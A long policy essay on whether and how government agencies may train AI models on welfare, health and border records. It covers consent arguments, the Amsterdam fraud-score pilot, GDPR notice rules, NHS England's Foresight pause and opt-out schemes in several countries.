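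**Consent bias.** Ploug argues that the risk of distorted results cannot create a duty to take part, and at most gives a reason to enforce a duty that already exists. But if a model trained only on volunteers would miss the sickest patients, that seems to be a reason for including everyone, whether or not each patient had a prior duty. Ploug also argues, fairly, that anyone who relies on consent bias should show that it is likely in the project at hand and would do real harm. How large the bias tends to be has to be measured.

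His most durable argument is about patients' values, and it applies even if the data are perfectly safe. One patient may be glad to help cancer research but object to helping a drug company, and another may have religious objections to a study of contraception. An ethics committee can't learn these values from a patient's file, so it can't weigh them on the patient's behalf.

It also supports less than the article's title suggests. Ploug defines consent as a choice made with adequate information and without undue influence, and leaves open which model should provide that choice. He favours meta consent, which lets people decide in advance how they want to be asked about each kind of use. An opt-out that people hear about might also satisfy his definition.

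### When the state holds the records

Ballantyne and Schaefer compare research with jury service and taxes, which the state already demands. Ploug replies that money is impersonal, while a health record is about somebody and contributes directly to a particular result, so that person has more of a stake in the result. Müller (2022), in *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development*, adds that a government can often repay misspent tax but can't take back leaked data.

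The census is a better comparison than tax. Many countries require people to give personal details in it, and few citizens think this is wrong. But census laws generally forbid officials to use the answers against the people who gave them. Compulsion is acceptable partly because of that protection, which a welfare office would not offer if it trained a model on former claimants' records and then used it to score them.

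Compulsion also weakens the appeal to fairness. Agencies were justified in making claimants report their income because they needed it to work out a payment, but that need ended when the claim closed. Mohamed Shareef, a former minister in the Maldives, similarly argues in GovInsider's *Digital consent is breaking down* that people who consented to the storage of their records have not thereby consented to training a model that will later assess their welfare eligibility.

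Claimants who distrust a welfare office can't switch to another, as they could with a shop, and this makes secrecy worse. In a Dutch doctoral thesis, Kersing (2026) quotes Ceylan, who calls welfare benefits a trap and wants to see every file and note that the municipality holds: "Nothing should be anonymous or happen without our knowledge." Ceylan is asking for notice and access, which an office could provide without offering a veto.

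The estimate of minimal risk also needs revising, since it came from American healthcare providers. The British parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded in *Rewiring the state* (June 2026) that the government was not meeting the security standards needed to prevent further massive data breaches. Müller also warns that a later government may misuse data that a decent one collected. Historians have found that regimes targeting parts of their population most often used data on ethnicity, religion, country of birth and native language. Agencies already hold much of this data, but a linked training set puts it in one place.

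Even without a change of government, data can end up serving a purpose that the people it describes would reject. Müller's example is a public set of over 110,000 chest X-rays. Researchers used it to train CheXNet, a model that detects pneumonia, and another team later used it to build a model that can match anonymous X-rays to named ones. Someone happy to contribute to the first project might be appalled by the second.

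The model may later score returning claimants. This is the most important change because Ballantyne and Schaefer's defence of enforcement depends on research not interfering in people's lives.

### A hospital forecast and a fraud score

Suppose a health ministry wants to predict how many beds each hospital will need next week. It trains a model on ten years of admissions, and the model outputs one number per hospital.

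Nearly every premise of the easy-rescue argument holds here. Patients can die when a ward has too few nurses, patients everywhere gain from better planning, and no prediction is about a particular person. The remaining risk is a leak, which the ministry can make less likely by pseudonymising the records and keeping them in a secure data environment, where approved staff can analyse but not remove them. The ministry might avoid most of this risk by using daily counts of admissions instead, which may be enough for a simple forecast.

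Müller sets seven conditions that a medical AI project should meet before anyone speaks of a duty to contribute. For example, re-identification must be improbable, everyone must benefit whatever their income, and nobody may reuse the data for another purpose without consent. Müller thinks very few projects qualify, but the bed forecast has a good chance. The benefit condition needs checking, because a model trained on past admissions will underestimate need in places where people had trouble getting into hospital.

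Ploug's point about values still applies, because somebody may object to any use of their record. But few people hold deep convictions about bed planning, and being asked can be a burden. In Dutch workshops for *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development* (Maris, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2026), participants wanted patients to have more control over their records but worried about overburdening them with requests, especially for research without a clear benefit to them. For the forecast, the ministry owes people notice and good security, but not an individual choice.

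The answer is different for a fraud score. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* examines a model that the city built and tried for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant. A flag did not mean rejection, but investigators could then demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home.

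The city trained the model on its own past investigations. Officials had labelled more than half of those cases "investigation worthy", whereas the ordinary process flagged about 7% of people on benefits. Among applicants whose applications needed no investigation, the first version wrongly flagged 44% of those who were not Dutch and 26% of those who were. The city adjusted the training data to correct this. In a live pilot in 2023, the model was instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations rose, but the chance of finding a problem barely changed. The city shelved the model that November, and according to openresearch.amsterdam, the council backed the decision the following April.

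The duty of easy rescue gives this project almost no support. Saving public money is a legitimate aim, but it doesn't rescue anyone from serious harm. The harm to an honest applicant whom the model flags is much greater than the small burden the duty can require, and it falls on the group whose records trained the model. Ballantyne and Schaefer's argument doesn't support the project either, since it covers health research that doesn't intervene in its subjects' lives.

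The argument from expectation is slightly stronger. Claimants know that welfare offices look for fraud, and probably expect it more than patients expect a bed forecast. But they expect a check on their own claim, and few would guess that the record of an investigation that cleared them had been used to train a model for judging others.

Asking each person for consent would work badly here. People who cheat would refuse, and so would many people the city had investigated for no good reason. Removing the latter group's cases would leave the model with even fewer examples of innocent people under suspicion, when the training data already contained too few.

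A government that wants a fraud score therefore has to justify it by showing that it protects public money fairly and better than caseworkers do. If it can show that, it can train the model without consent under a specific law, with published error rates and a way for people to challenge a flag. Otherwise, even consent from every claimant wouldn't make the score acceptable. Shareef recommends limits on use for similar reasons, since they bind the agency whatever people agreed to.

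This is hard to show when fraud is uncommon. In an answer recorded in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the British welfare department put benefit fraud at 2.2% of spending. If the same share of claimants were cheating, a model that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else would flag about 116 of every 1,000 claimants, 98 of them honest.

In the same answer, from October 2026, the department said it did not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that it was testing a model to choose claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Both can be true, because a review checks for mistakes as well as fraud, but the difference may not reassure a claimant who has to prove their circumstances again.

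### Questions for sorting uses

Most projects, including the welfare office's early-help model, fall between the bed forecast and the fraud score. Five questions help to place the model.

- **Who benefits?** The duty to contribute has some force if the model prevents serious hardship for people like those in the records. It has much less if the main result is a smaller budget. The early-help model passes if the office uses it to offer extra support, but would look worse if the office mainly used it to decide whose support to cut.
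- **Who bears the risk?** People have a stronger claim to a choice when the model may later score them. A former claimant who returns could be wrongly flagged for early help, which costs them an unnecessary appointment. This is tolerable as long as a flag can't lead to a penalty or an investigation.
- **Could the person have expected the use?** Former claimants probably didn't expect the office to train a model on their claims, so it owes them notice at the very least.
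- **Does a company gain?** Ballantyne and Schaefer would rule out commercial use. A more permissive approach, data solidarity, would have companies share the profits with the public, according to *Consumer health technology data in the German healthcare system*. If a contractor wants to keep the claims to improve products for other clients, the appeal to civic duty no longer works, and the contractor should have to ask.
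- **Is refusal costly?** Where saying no could delay a payment, strict limits on use protect people better than a form. Former claimants have no payment at stake, so the office can offer them a genuine opt-out, provided that it keeps refusals off the file that caseworkers see.

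## Telling people their records will be used

Whichever permission model it chooses, the welfare office has to notify its former claimants before it trains the early-help model, since they can't agree to or refuse a use they haven't heard of. The GDPR sets out what a notice must contain and when it is due.

### What a notice contains and when it is due

The duty depends on where the data came from. Article 13 covers data the person supplied, such as the earnings a claimant wrote on the form. Article 14 covers data the agency got from anyone else, such as an employer or the tax office. A linked training set contains both kinds, so the office has to satisfy both articles.

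| | Article 13 | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | The person | Anyone else |
| First notice due | At collection | Within a month at most, and sooner if the agency contacts the person or passes the data on |
| New purpose | Before the new use starts | Before the new use starts |
| Exceptions | The person already has the information | The same, and also where informing people is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, where a law expressly provides for obtaining or disclosing the data, or where professional secrecy applies |

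The notice must identify the agency and its data protection officer and state the purpose, the legal ground, who will receive the data and how long the agency will keep them. It must also explain people's rights, including the right to complain to the regulator. Article 14 also requires the notice to give the kinds of data and their source. European regulators recommend leaving a reasonable interval between the notice and the new use. For the welfare office, the new use begins when it copies the closed claims, long before it trains a model.

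An agency that relies on its public task must also tell people about their right to object, clearly and separately from other information, even in a notice-only letter. A former claimant can object for reasons to do with their own situation, and the office must then stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. An opt-out gives people more control because they don't need a reason.

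The GDPR's exception for disproportionate effort appears only in Article 14, which covers data obtained from other sources, so the office can't use it to avoid telling people about a new use of what they wrote on their own claim forms. Recital 62 lists the factors for judging the effort: the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards in place. The regulators' guidelines give the example of historians with a 50-year-old dataset on 20,000 people and no contact details. The office has names and last known addresses, so its case for the exception is much weaker. If a letter costs €1, writing to a million former claimants costs €1 million, which is a lot for a three-month pilot but modest for a tool the office will use for ten years. An agency that relies on the exception must still protect people's interests, including by publishing the information.

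The UK's 2025 Act extends the exception to Article 13 for research and statistics. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposed a similar exception for research. It is not clear that either would cover an office that plans to score claimants.

Agencies also need to tell people when they transfer records to one another. In the *Bara* case, Romania's tax authority gave self-employed people's income data to the health insurance fund, which then demanded unpaid contributions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015, under the law that preceded the GDPR, that the authorities should have informed the people affected. The two bodies had an agreement on the transfer, but they had never officially published it.

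### Registers as notice

An agency that doesn't have to write to people individually can publish the information in a public register. A register of data uses lists who received which data and why. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, keeps one. A register of algorithms, such as the Dutch national register or the British government's transparency records, describes the tools an agency uses. The former claimant, whose file goes into the training set, needs the register of data uses, while the returning claimant, who gets a score, needs the register of algorithms. If an office registers only the finished tool, the people in the training data find out too late, after their records have been used.

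People can only use a register if they know it exists. Under the regulators' guidelines, agencies should therefore actively give people the information, or at least direct them to it, where Articles 13 and 14 apply in full. A register is more useful to journalists, campaigners and professional bodies, who do check it and can warn everyone else.

That works only if the entries are complete and correct, and somebody has to check them. NHS England has an Advisory Group for Data, a panel of independent members and staff that comments on requests for records. In June 2025, the group found that a link on a trauma registry's page did not lead to its privacy notice (NHS England, 2025). At a meeting in May, it had found that the privacy notice for an Oxford study contradicted the application on whether some participants had been asked to consent again (NHS England, *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)*,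 2025). At the same meeting, it repeated its advice that the University of Manchester, which runs many evaluations under one agreement, should publish a list of the projects its own committee approves. A register can miss projects under an umbrella agreement like Manchester's, because it shows the agreement and the projects start later.

### Foresight

Foresight is a generative AI model that predicts a patient's next medical event from earlier ones, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. The first version, described in *Foresight* (2022), learned from free text in the records of two London NHS trusts and from an American intensive care dataset.

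On 7 May 2025, King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) announced a national version of Foresight, built with University College London on the records of 57 million people in England. The records covered November 2018 to the end of 2023 and, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, included over 10 billion events of more than 40,000 types, such as admissions, diagnoses and medications. The data and the model stayed in NHS England's secure data environment. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but, according to NHS England, had no access to the data or the model.

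One source was the pandemic GP dataset, the coded family-doctor records that the NHS has collected since 2020 for Covid-19 purposes. It excludes patients who had opted out at their own practice, but the national data opt-out does not apply to pandemic uses.

For most of these patients, the announcement was the first realistic chance to hear about the training, which was already under way, but it informed them poorly. King's College London gave hospital admissions and Covid vaccination as examples of the data and didn't mention family doctors' records. It described the records as data "from which personal information has been stripped away", while Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, called them "anonymised" and the British Heart Foundation called them "anonymous". The records were pseudonymised, which makes them personal data for NHS England.

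The announcement mentioned that the pilot was restricted to Covid-related research. medConfidential, which campaigns on the confidentiality of medical records, claims in *The Adolescent Health Study* that the original briefing barely mentioned this and that the organisations edited their pages after the row began. That is at most partly right, since Digital Health News' *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* reported the restriction while the pilot was still running.

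#### The doctors' objection and the pause

In early June, the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) objected that nobody had told it that records collected from GP practices for Covid research were training an AI model. Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reported that the committee asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The BMA also wanted written assurances, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. In an RCGP statement (2025), its chair, Kamila Hawthorne, pointed out that GPs are themselves data controllers, meaning they are legally responsible for how their patients' records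 are used.

NHS England paused the project and asked its data protection officer to review it. According to the Advisory Group's minutes of 5 June, the research team also could not start any new projects under the agreement that Foresight had used.

#### Who approved the training

NHS England told Digital Health News, accurately, that a GP advisory group had reviewed the data sharing agreement, but this doesn't answer the doctors' complaint. The reviews took place in June 2020 and July 2021, according to the minutes of 12 June in NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025). The Foresight project began in 2023, according to medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint addressed to the ICO that July. The group had reviewed an umbrella agreement for Covid research by a consortium of universities, and there is no public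 record that anyone showed it the AI project.

The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), coordinates the consortium, and a board at the centre approved individual projects. King's College London describes these approvals as rigorous and says members of the public took part. But NHS England's register had only an entry for the umbrella agreement, with 49 linked datasets. medConfidential found the fullest description of Foresight on the centre's own website, which a patient would have had to know existed to look there.

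On 12 June the Advisory Group reviewed the consortium's eight remaining projects to judge whether Covid was central enough to each. It supported four and did not support the other four, which included a simulation of aortic disease and a study of hospital use in the last year of life. medConfidential wrongly says that the group rejected a majority, but even half shows how loosely the term "Covid research" was being used. The group also asked whether any of the eight would use AI.

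#### The regulator and the preprint

medConfidential also argued that the training data were identifiable. The dates on which a woman gave birth to three children are almost certainly unique to her, and anyone who recognised her by them could read the rest of her linked record. NHS England's defence is that only approved researchers can enter the environment and that staff check any results before they leave. Those controls make misuse less likely, but they don't make the records anonymous.

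The ICO's conclusions are known only second-hand. According to medConfidential, the regulator was already looking into a BMA complaint. It found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, and it accepted that Foresight was a Covid project, relying on what HDR UK had told NHS England. The ICO's disclosure log entry *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) shows that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model when someone requested it.

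In passages medConfidential quotes from their August 2026 preprint, the researchers report that by the time of the pause they had trained several versions of the model, one on the full dataset. They had also predicted "direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes" and run initial evaluations, but had not yet asked to take any results out of the environment.

medConfidential draws two conclusions from the preprint. One is that HDR UK misled the regulator, because the preprint tells people who want access to the data to contact HDR UK first. A contact address is thin evidence, since a coordinator can pass requests on. The approvals board is better evidence, and the ICO's report would show what the regulator made of it.

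The other appears in medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), which argues that the ministers' praise in May 2025 had no basis if no results had left the environment. This is too strong, because the researchers could see their results inside the environment, and the announcement mostly described what the model might do, citing the published study of the earlier version. But NHS England's case study went further, stating that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits", and nobody outside the project can check that claim.

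The project has not resumed, and medConfidential says nobody has applied to the Advisory Group to restart it. NHS England has not published its data protection officer's review, and the ICO's report also seems to be unpublished. NHS England's representative updated the group in August 2025, but the minutes record only that he gave an oral update in a confidential session (NHS England, 2025). In 2026, new government Directions allowed uses of the pandemic GP dataset beyond Covid, but they don't settle whether the earlier training was within the rules.

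Writing to 57 million people might well have been disproportionate, but adding the project to the register and taking it to the GP advisory group would have taken almost no effort. The doctors could then have objected before the training.

### Face images from South Korea's border

From 2019, South Korea's justice ministry worked with the science ministry on a system to recognise travellers' faces at airports. It gave the private companies developing the system about 170 million face images of Koreans and foreigners from immigration files to train and test their algorithms. The public found out in October 2021, through the press and a member of parliament.

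The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, ruled on the case in April 2022. It sided with the ministry on whether the data was used for a permitted purpose. Immigration law allowed officials to use biometric data to check travellers, and the commission considered that training a system to do those checks served the same purpose. It also treated the companies as the ministry's contractors rather than outside parties, so the ministry didn't need consent to share the data with them.

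The commission found that the ministry had breached its disclosure duty by failing to publish that it had contracted out the processing, or to whom. It fined the ministry 1 million won, about US$800.

Norway's Datatilsynet was more demanding about NAV's sick-leave model. It accepted that the law might cover using a model but doubted that it covered training one on old records. The Korean approach lets almost any agency train on its files if the model will do the agency's own job. That leaves disclosure as people's main protection, and a US$800 fine is unlikely to make a ministry take disclosure seriously. Few travellers would have read a contractor list on a ministry website, but campaigners might have used one to find the project in its first year.

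### The care.data leaflet

NHS England planned to extract coded records from GP practices into a national database called care.data, for planning and research. In January 2014 it tried to tell everyone in England about the plan by sending households a leaflet entitled *Better information means better care*.

The following month, the polling firm ICM asked 860 adults about it for BBC radio. Only 29% recalled getting the leaflet, and 45% were unaware of the plan. Recall understates how many people read the leaflet, because some will have forgotten it. Still, at least 26% knew about the plan without remembering the leaflet, probably because they had heard about it elsewhere, such as in the news, where much of the coverage was hostile.

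The care.data leaflet wasn't addressed to anyone by name, so it was easy to mistake for advertising. It didn't name the programme, and anyone who wanted to object had to contact their GP practice because there was no form. NHS England postponed the data extraction in February 2014 and closed the programme in 2016.

A welfare office can address its letters to people by name, which should help, but former claimants move house. Suppose 70% of the addresses are still right and 60% of the people who get the letter read it. Then only 42% of former claimants would learn about the training from the letter. The office should also send text messages, post the notice in people's online accounts and brief the advice charities that claimants turn to.

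### A notice for the welfare office

This letter would suit the early-help model. The statute, dates and company are invented.

> **We plan to use your old claim to build a prediction tool.** You claimed unemployment benefit from us between 2016 and 2025. From 1 June we will use closed claims, including yours, to build a computer model that estimates which new claimants may need extra help to find work, so that our staff can contact them early. We will use the dates of your claim, what we paid you, your region and your past earnings, which we got from the tax office. We will replace your name with a code, but the records will still be about you. We will not use health information. Nothing about your old claim will change. If you claim again, the model will make an estimate about you, and a member of staff will see it. We will not use the estimate to cut your payment or to investigate you.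 Norddata Ltd will build the model on our computers and may not keep your records. We will delete the copy used for training after two years. We plan to rebuild the model every year with newer claims. Section 12 of the Benefits Act allows us to do this. **You have the right to object.** Tell us by 1 May if something about your situation means we should not use your claim. We will reply within a month, and your objection will not appear on the file that our caseworkers see. You can also ask for a copy of your records, have mistakes corrected, or complain to the data protection authority. Call us or write to our data protection officer at the address below.

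The third paragraph is the most important because it describes what could happen to the reader. An office that wants to keep the option of using the score for fraud checks can't truthfully include it, so the office should decide whether to rule out that use before it writes to anyone. The letter avoids the word "anonymous". If the office chose an opt-out, it would replace the paragraph on objecting with a form that doesn't ask for reasons.

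Before sending the letters, the office should publish their text in its register and give it to the people who will answer questions, including caseworkers and the bodies that supplied the data.

### Signs that a notice has failed

The office could test the letter cheaply by asking 20 former claimants to read a draft and explain what will happen if they claim again. If several think their old claim is being reopened, the letter needs rewriting. A few weeks after the mailing, the office could telephone a random sample of 400 people and ask whether they remember the letter, which would give a result accurate to about five percentage points. If the share who remember it is no higher than it was for the care.data leaflet, the office will have met a formal duty without informing most people.

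Other signs need no survey:

- Post comes back unopened, mostly from one district or age group.
- Complaints rise after a newspaper story, when the letters had produced hardly any. A very low number of objections is weak evidence of approval if most people never read the letter.
- A body that supplied records says it wasn't aware of the project, as GP leaders in England said about Foresight.
- The letter, the register and the press release describe the data differently.
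- Another team asks for the scores, and the letter doesn't mention that use. That is a new purpose, and the office owes people another notice before it agrees.

If the office finds any of these before it copies the claims, it can postpone the training and write to people again. After copying them, it can still correct the notice before the next yearly rebuild, but the correction will come too late for the people in the first training set.

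## Offering an opt-out

Adding a form to the bottom of the welfare office's letter is the easy part of offering an opt-out. The office then has to match each refusal to the right claims and remove them from every training set it builds, this year and at each later rebuild. People also have some legal rights to refuse, whatever the office offers.

### From a form to a removed record

Since 2018, England's national data opt-out has let patients stop the use of their confidential health information for research and planning. NHS Digital, the health service's data agency until it merged into NHS England in 2023, wrote most of the rules.

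Patients can register an opt-out online, in the NHS app, by phone or on paper. According to NHS Digital's *Setting an opt-out*, the service checks who they are and shows one statement: "I allow my confidential patient information to be used for research and planning." Anyone who wants to opt out answers no. People can choose for themselves from age 13, and parents choose for younger children. The phone and paper routes would matter even more to a welfare office, because many former claimants no longer have a working online account.

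The service stores the choice against the patient's NHS number, which identifies one person across the health service. A welfare office can do the same if it has a national insurance or personal identity number for every claim. Matching people by name and old address is much less reliable. If 20,000 people refuse and the office fails to match 2% of them, 400 people's claims will stay in the training set against their wishes without anyone noticing.

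Before releasing records, a hospital has to check them for opt-outs. NHS Digital's *Check for National Data Opt-outs Service* takes a file containing only NHS numbers, deletes the numbers of people who have opted out and sends back the rest, usually within an hour. The hospital then releases only the records whose numbers came back. When NHS Digital releases data itself, it removes the whole record of anyone who has opted out, tells the recipient how many patients are missing and forbids any attempt to identify them.

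The list of refusals has to be checked before every extract because it keeps changing. A new choice can take up to 21 days to apply, according to NHS Digital's *How opt-outs are recorded and managed*. A file that has already been sent out still contains the records of people who refuse afterwards.

The English service provides 20 invented patients for testing, half of them with opt-outs. The office can take a similar precaution by adding a few invented people with opt-outs to its claims database. If any of them turn up in the training set, the removal step is broken.

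The office also has to deal with the refuser's details in other people's claims. Benefit files name partners and children, so a woman who opts out may still appear in her former husband's claim. The simplest remedy is to leave other household members' details out of the training data and keep only the number of members.

The office also has to publish the uses that an opt-out won't stop, preferably on the form itself, and let people opt back in as easily as they opted out. In England, a patient's choice stands until they change it and still applies after they die, according to NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out*.

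### The right to object

Article 21 of the GDPR gives people the right to object, which the office's letter has to mention. Unlike an opt-out, an objection requires a reason. A former claimant might explain that a violent ex-partner works for the contractor. While the office considers this, she can ask it not to use her claim. She can then have the training copy deleted, unless the office has compelling grounds that outweigh her interests or needs the data for a legal claim.

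An office with a million claims will rarely have compelling grounds for insisting on using any one of them for training, so most of the work of handling objections is reading people's reasons. If 1% of a million former claimants objected and each letter took 20 minutes, the office would spend about 3,300 hours on them, or two people's work for a year. An opt-out that asks for no reason would save most of that time.

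Agencies can refuse objections more easily when the purpose is research or statistics. Under Article 21(6), people can still object for reasons specific to their situation, but the agency may refuse without showing compelling grounds if the processing is necessary for a task in the public interest.

How much of the right to object remains depends on how necessity is judged. An objection will almost always succeed if the project must need that particular person's record. If the project only has to need personal records in general, a health ministry or public university will usually be able to refuse the objection. The wording supports the second reading a little better, because it refers to "the processing" rather than to one person's data. Article 89 also lets national law remove the right where objections would make the research impossible or seriously impair it.

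An agency therefore benefits considerably from calling its training "research". The welfare office can't rely on that label for a tool it intends to use on individual claimants.

### The opt-out in the European Health Data Space

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) gives people a stronger right over their health records. It sets up the European Health Data Space, in which public bodies, researchers and companies can apply to a national "health data access body" for permission to use health data. Hospitals, insurers and registries must then supply the data.

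Article 53 permits scientific research related to health or care, among other purposes, and expressly includes the "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", AI systems among them. The research must contribute to public health or to assessing health technology, or ensure high quality and safety in care, medicines or devices. Applicants work in a secure environment and may take out only data that aren't personal. The access bodies will have to decide whether a trained model counts as personal data, which is hard when the model may have memorised parts of its training set.

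Article 54 bans some uses, including advertising and decisions that harm people on the basis of their own health data. A welfare ministry couldn't use this route to find claimants whose medical records suggest they are fit for work.

Under Article 71, anyone can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can reverse the choice later. The EU-funded, non-binding *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (Misek, Bencze and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a separate right. It applies whatever legal ground the data user has under the GDPR, and the public-interest exception for research doesn't weaken it.

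It has other limits:

- **Earlier permits continue.** An opt-out affects only permits approved after it. A permit can last up to ten years, with one extension of up to ten more, so a person who refuses a week too late may stay in a dataset for a very long time.
- **The person must be identifiable.** A hospital that no longer needs to know whose data it holds doesn't have to keep identifying details just to honour opt-outs.
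- **It stops at the border.** Misek and colleagues point out that opting out in one country has no effect on records held in another. A Belgian who had an operation in France would need to opt out in both.
- **It covers only this route.** A cancer registry that shares data under a separate national law can go on doing so.

Member states may also pass laws that override the opt-out. To use this exception, an applicant must be a public body working in public health, or somebody carrying out public health tasks or acting for a public authority. It must need the data for public health, policymaking, official statistics or research of important public interest, and be unable to get them another way in time. A company training a product on its own account can't use the exception, but one commissioned by a health ministry perhaps could, so the national laws will be worth reading closely when they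 appear.

Countries have to name their access bodies by 26 March 2027. The rules on reuse, including the opt-out, apply from 26 March 2029, and those for genetic data, clinical trials and research cohorts from 26 March 2031.

### England's opt-out rate since 2021

On 12 May 2021 the government launched a plan to copy the coded records of GP patients in England into one central database. Campaigners complained about a lack of openness and urged people to opt out. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,339,862 new opt-outs between the end of May and the end of June, while the share of patients who had opted out rose from 2.77% to 4.97%. The technology news site DIGIT reported that NHS Digital postponed the collection to September and then, in July, put it on hold with no new date.

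The opt-out rate didn't fall after the plan was shelved. It was 5.39% in November 2021, 5.40% in January 2024 and 5.7% on 23 June 2026. The last figure comes from *A State of the Nation* (2026), a review by Understanding Patient Data, a British organisation that studies public views on health data. These totals don't measure how many individuals changed their minds, but many people who opted out because of one database have probably kept their records out of unrelated studies for five years.

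In June 2026, 6.4% of women and 5.0% of men had opted out, and the rate in London was 7%. Tazare and colleagues found bigger gaps in 2021. At the end of June 2021, 11.35% of patients in Oldham had opted out, compared with 2.31% in Doncaster. During that month, the rate rose from 2.89% to 6.04% among people in their forties but barely changed among children under ten and people over ninety.

Opt-out rates showed no clear link with how deprived an area was. Some of the local variation may reflect decisions by GP practices rather than patients' views, because an analysis of 2017 data suggested that a few practices had opted their patients out by default.

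### What the English opt-out doesn't stop

Nicola Byrne, who advises the English health system on confidentiality, warned in the National Data Guardian's *Annual report 2024-25* (2025) that, because of exemptions, the opt-out doesn't offer what many people believe it does. NHS Digital's *When does a national data opt-out not apply?* lists the main exemptions, which cover uses that the patient has specifically agreed to, the control of infectious diseases and other risks to public health, disclosures with an overriding public interest, and anything that a law or court requires.

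The opt-out also does not cover data that the health service treats as anonymous. For NHS Digital, this included pseudonymised records released under a contract and a data sharing agreement. This exemption matters most for AI, because developers usually want such records. Tazare and colleagues, who work with these data, nevertheless describe the opt-out as covering most research, including research on de-identified datasets. Practice may differ between the bodies that release data, but patients are unlikely to know the rule if specialists describe it differently.

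NHS England's *Programmes to which the National Data Opt-Out should not be applied* lists more than 30 further exceptions. Most are audits of care quality, such as those for stroke and hip fracture. Others are the national system that monitors drug and alcohol treatment, three local studies of self-harm, and a scheme in Somerset that sorts patients by their risk of liver disease. Some patients may have opted out because they have records like these.

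Some exceptions to the opt-out are easy to defend. Byrne supported one for a survey of parents whose babies had needed neonatal care, because people who opt out of research don't generally expect the health service to stop asking about their own treatment. The survey team also can't see who has opted out, so it couldn't correct for their absence. But she complains of a lack of candour and wants any reformed opt-out to explain why some uses are essential. The health department is reviewing the scheme.

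The Federated Data Platform shows that an opt-out may not cover the system people are worried about. Hospitals use this software, supplied by the American company Palantir, to manage beds and waiting lists. Opt-outs rose noticeably in May and June 2026, around the time of news stories about Palantir, cyberattacks and digital identity. But the opt-out doesn't apply to the platform. The NHS's *Make your choice about sharing data from your health records* says this is because the platform processes data for patients' own care. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS* (2026), a written answer to parliament, the minister Zubir Ahmed said that no product on the platform currently has to apply the opt-out, but that one would have to if its purpose required it. The web page doesn't tell patients that this could change.

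#### Several opt-outs at once

A patient in England may need more than one opt-out. According to NHS Kent and Medway, a GP opt-out stops the practice from sharing records for research and planning, while the national opt-out covers most NHS organisations. The register of cancers, rare diseases and congenital anomalies has a separate opt-out.

The 2021 episode shows the drawback of this arrangement. NHS Digital planned to collect the GP records under a legal power that the national opt-out doesn't cover. Patients who wanted to keep their records out of the new database had to use the GP opt-out by the June deadline. The national opt-out, which 1.3 million people used that month, could limit some later uses of their records but did not exempt them from the planned collection.

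#### People who think they have opted out

About one in four people polled by Understanding Patient Data report having opted out of sharing health data. In the May 2026 wave, summarised in *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, the figure was 27%, while the national opt-out register stood at 5.62%. Even if everyone on the register were among those 27%, about four in five of those who say they have opted out would have no national opt-out.

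The comparison is rough because the poll covers the whole UK and the register only England, and some respondents will have used the GP opt-out. Others may have refused cookies on a health website, or ticked a box at a hospital, and remembered it as this opt-out. But most of these explanations still involve people being confused about what they have refused. People who wrongly believe they have opted out won't try again, so their records go into the data with no sign that they object.

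In the same wave, 36% of respondents didn't know they could opt out, which is another reason not to read a low refusal rate as approval.

### Australia, Germany and Iceland

My Health Record is an online summary of a person's health information that Australian patients and their doctors can see. It began in 2012 as an opt-in scheme, and most people never signed up. The government then tried an opt-out in two regions in 2016, where under 2% of people refused, and extended it to the whole country in July 2018. There was an outcry because the law let police see records without a court order and required cancelled records to be kept for decades. Parliament changed both rules that November, and the government twice extended the deadline, finally to 31 January 2019. About 2.5 million people, or 9.9%, opted out, five times the rate in the trials, which suggests that a pilot with little publicity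 is a poor guide to how many people will refuse once a scheme is in the news.

A 2018 Australian framework lets people keep their health record for their doctors but refuse its reuse for research. It also excludes insurers.

Germany's electronic patient record also moved from opt-in to opt-out. Under the opt-in system, which began in 2021, about 1% of people with public health insurance signed up. In 2025 the insurers created a record for everyone who hadn't objected, about 70 million people. Roughly one in 20 objected. The law provides for pseudonymised data from these records to go to a national research data centre, where permitted uses include training and testing AI for healthcare. Patients can object to this and still keep the record.

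But the same centre receives the insurers' billing data, including diagnoses and prescriptions, and the 2024 law on research use gave patients no right to opt out of that. Campaigners have challenged the billing collection in court. A German patient who switches off research in the app could easily believe that no researcher will see their diagnoses. The European Health Data Space should narrow this gap from 2029, because its opt-out covers reimbursement claims that researchers obtain through the new permits.

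In December 1998 Iceland's parliament authorised a database of the whole nation's health records, and the company deCODE Genetics received an exclusive licence to build and run it. The scheme, which later collapsed, presumed consent. People could keep their records out of the database, but the law gave them no right to remove records already in it. About 20,000 people, roughly 7% of the population, opted out.

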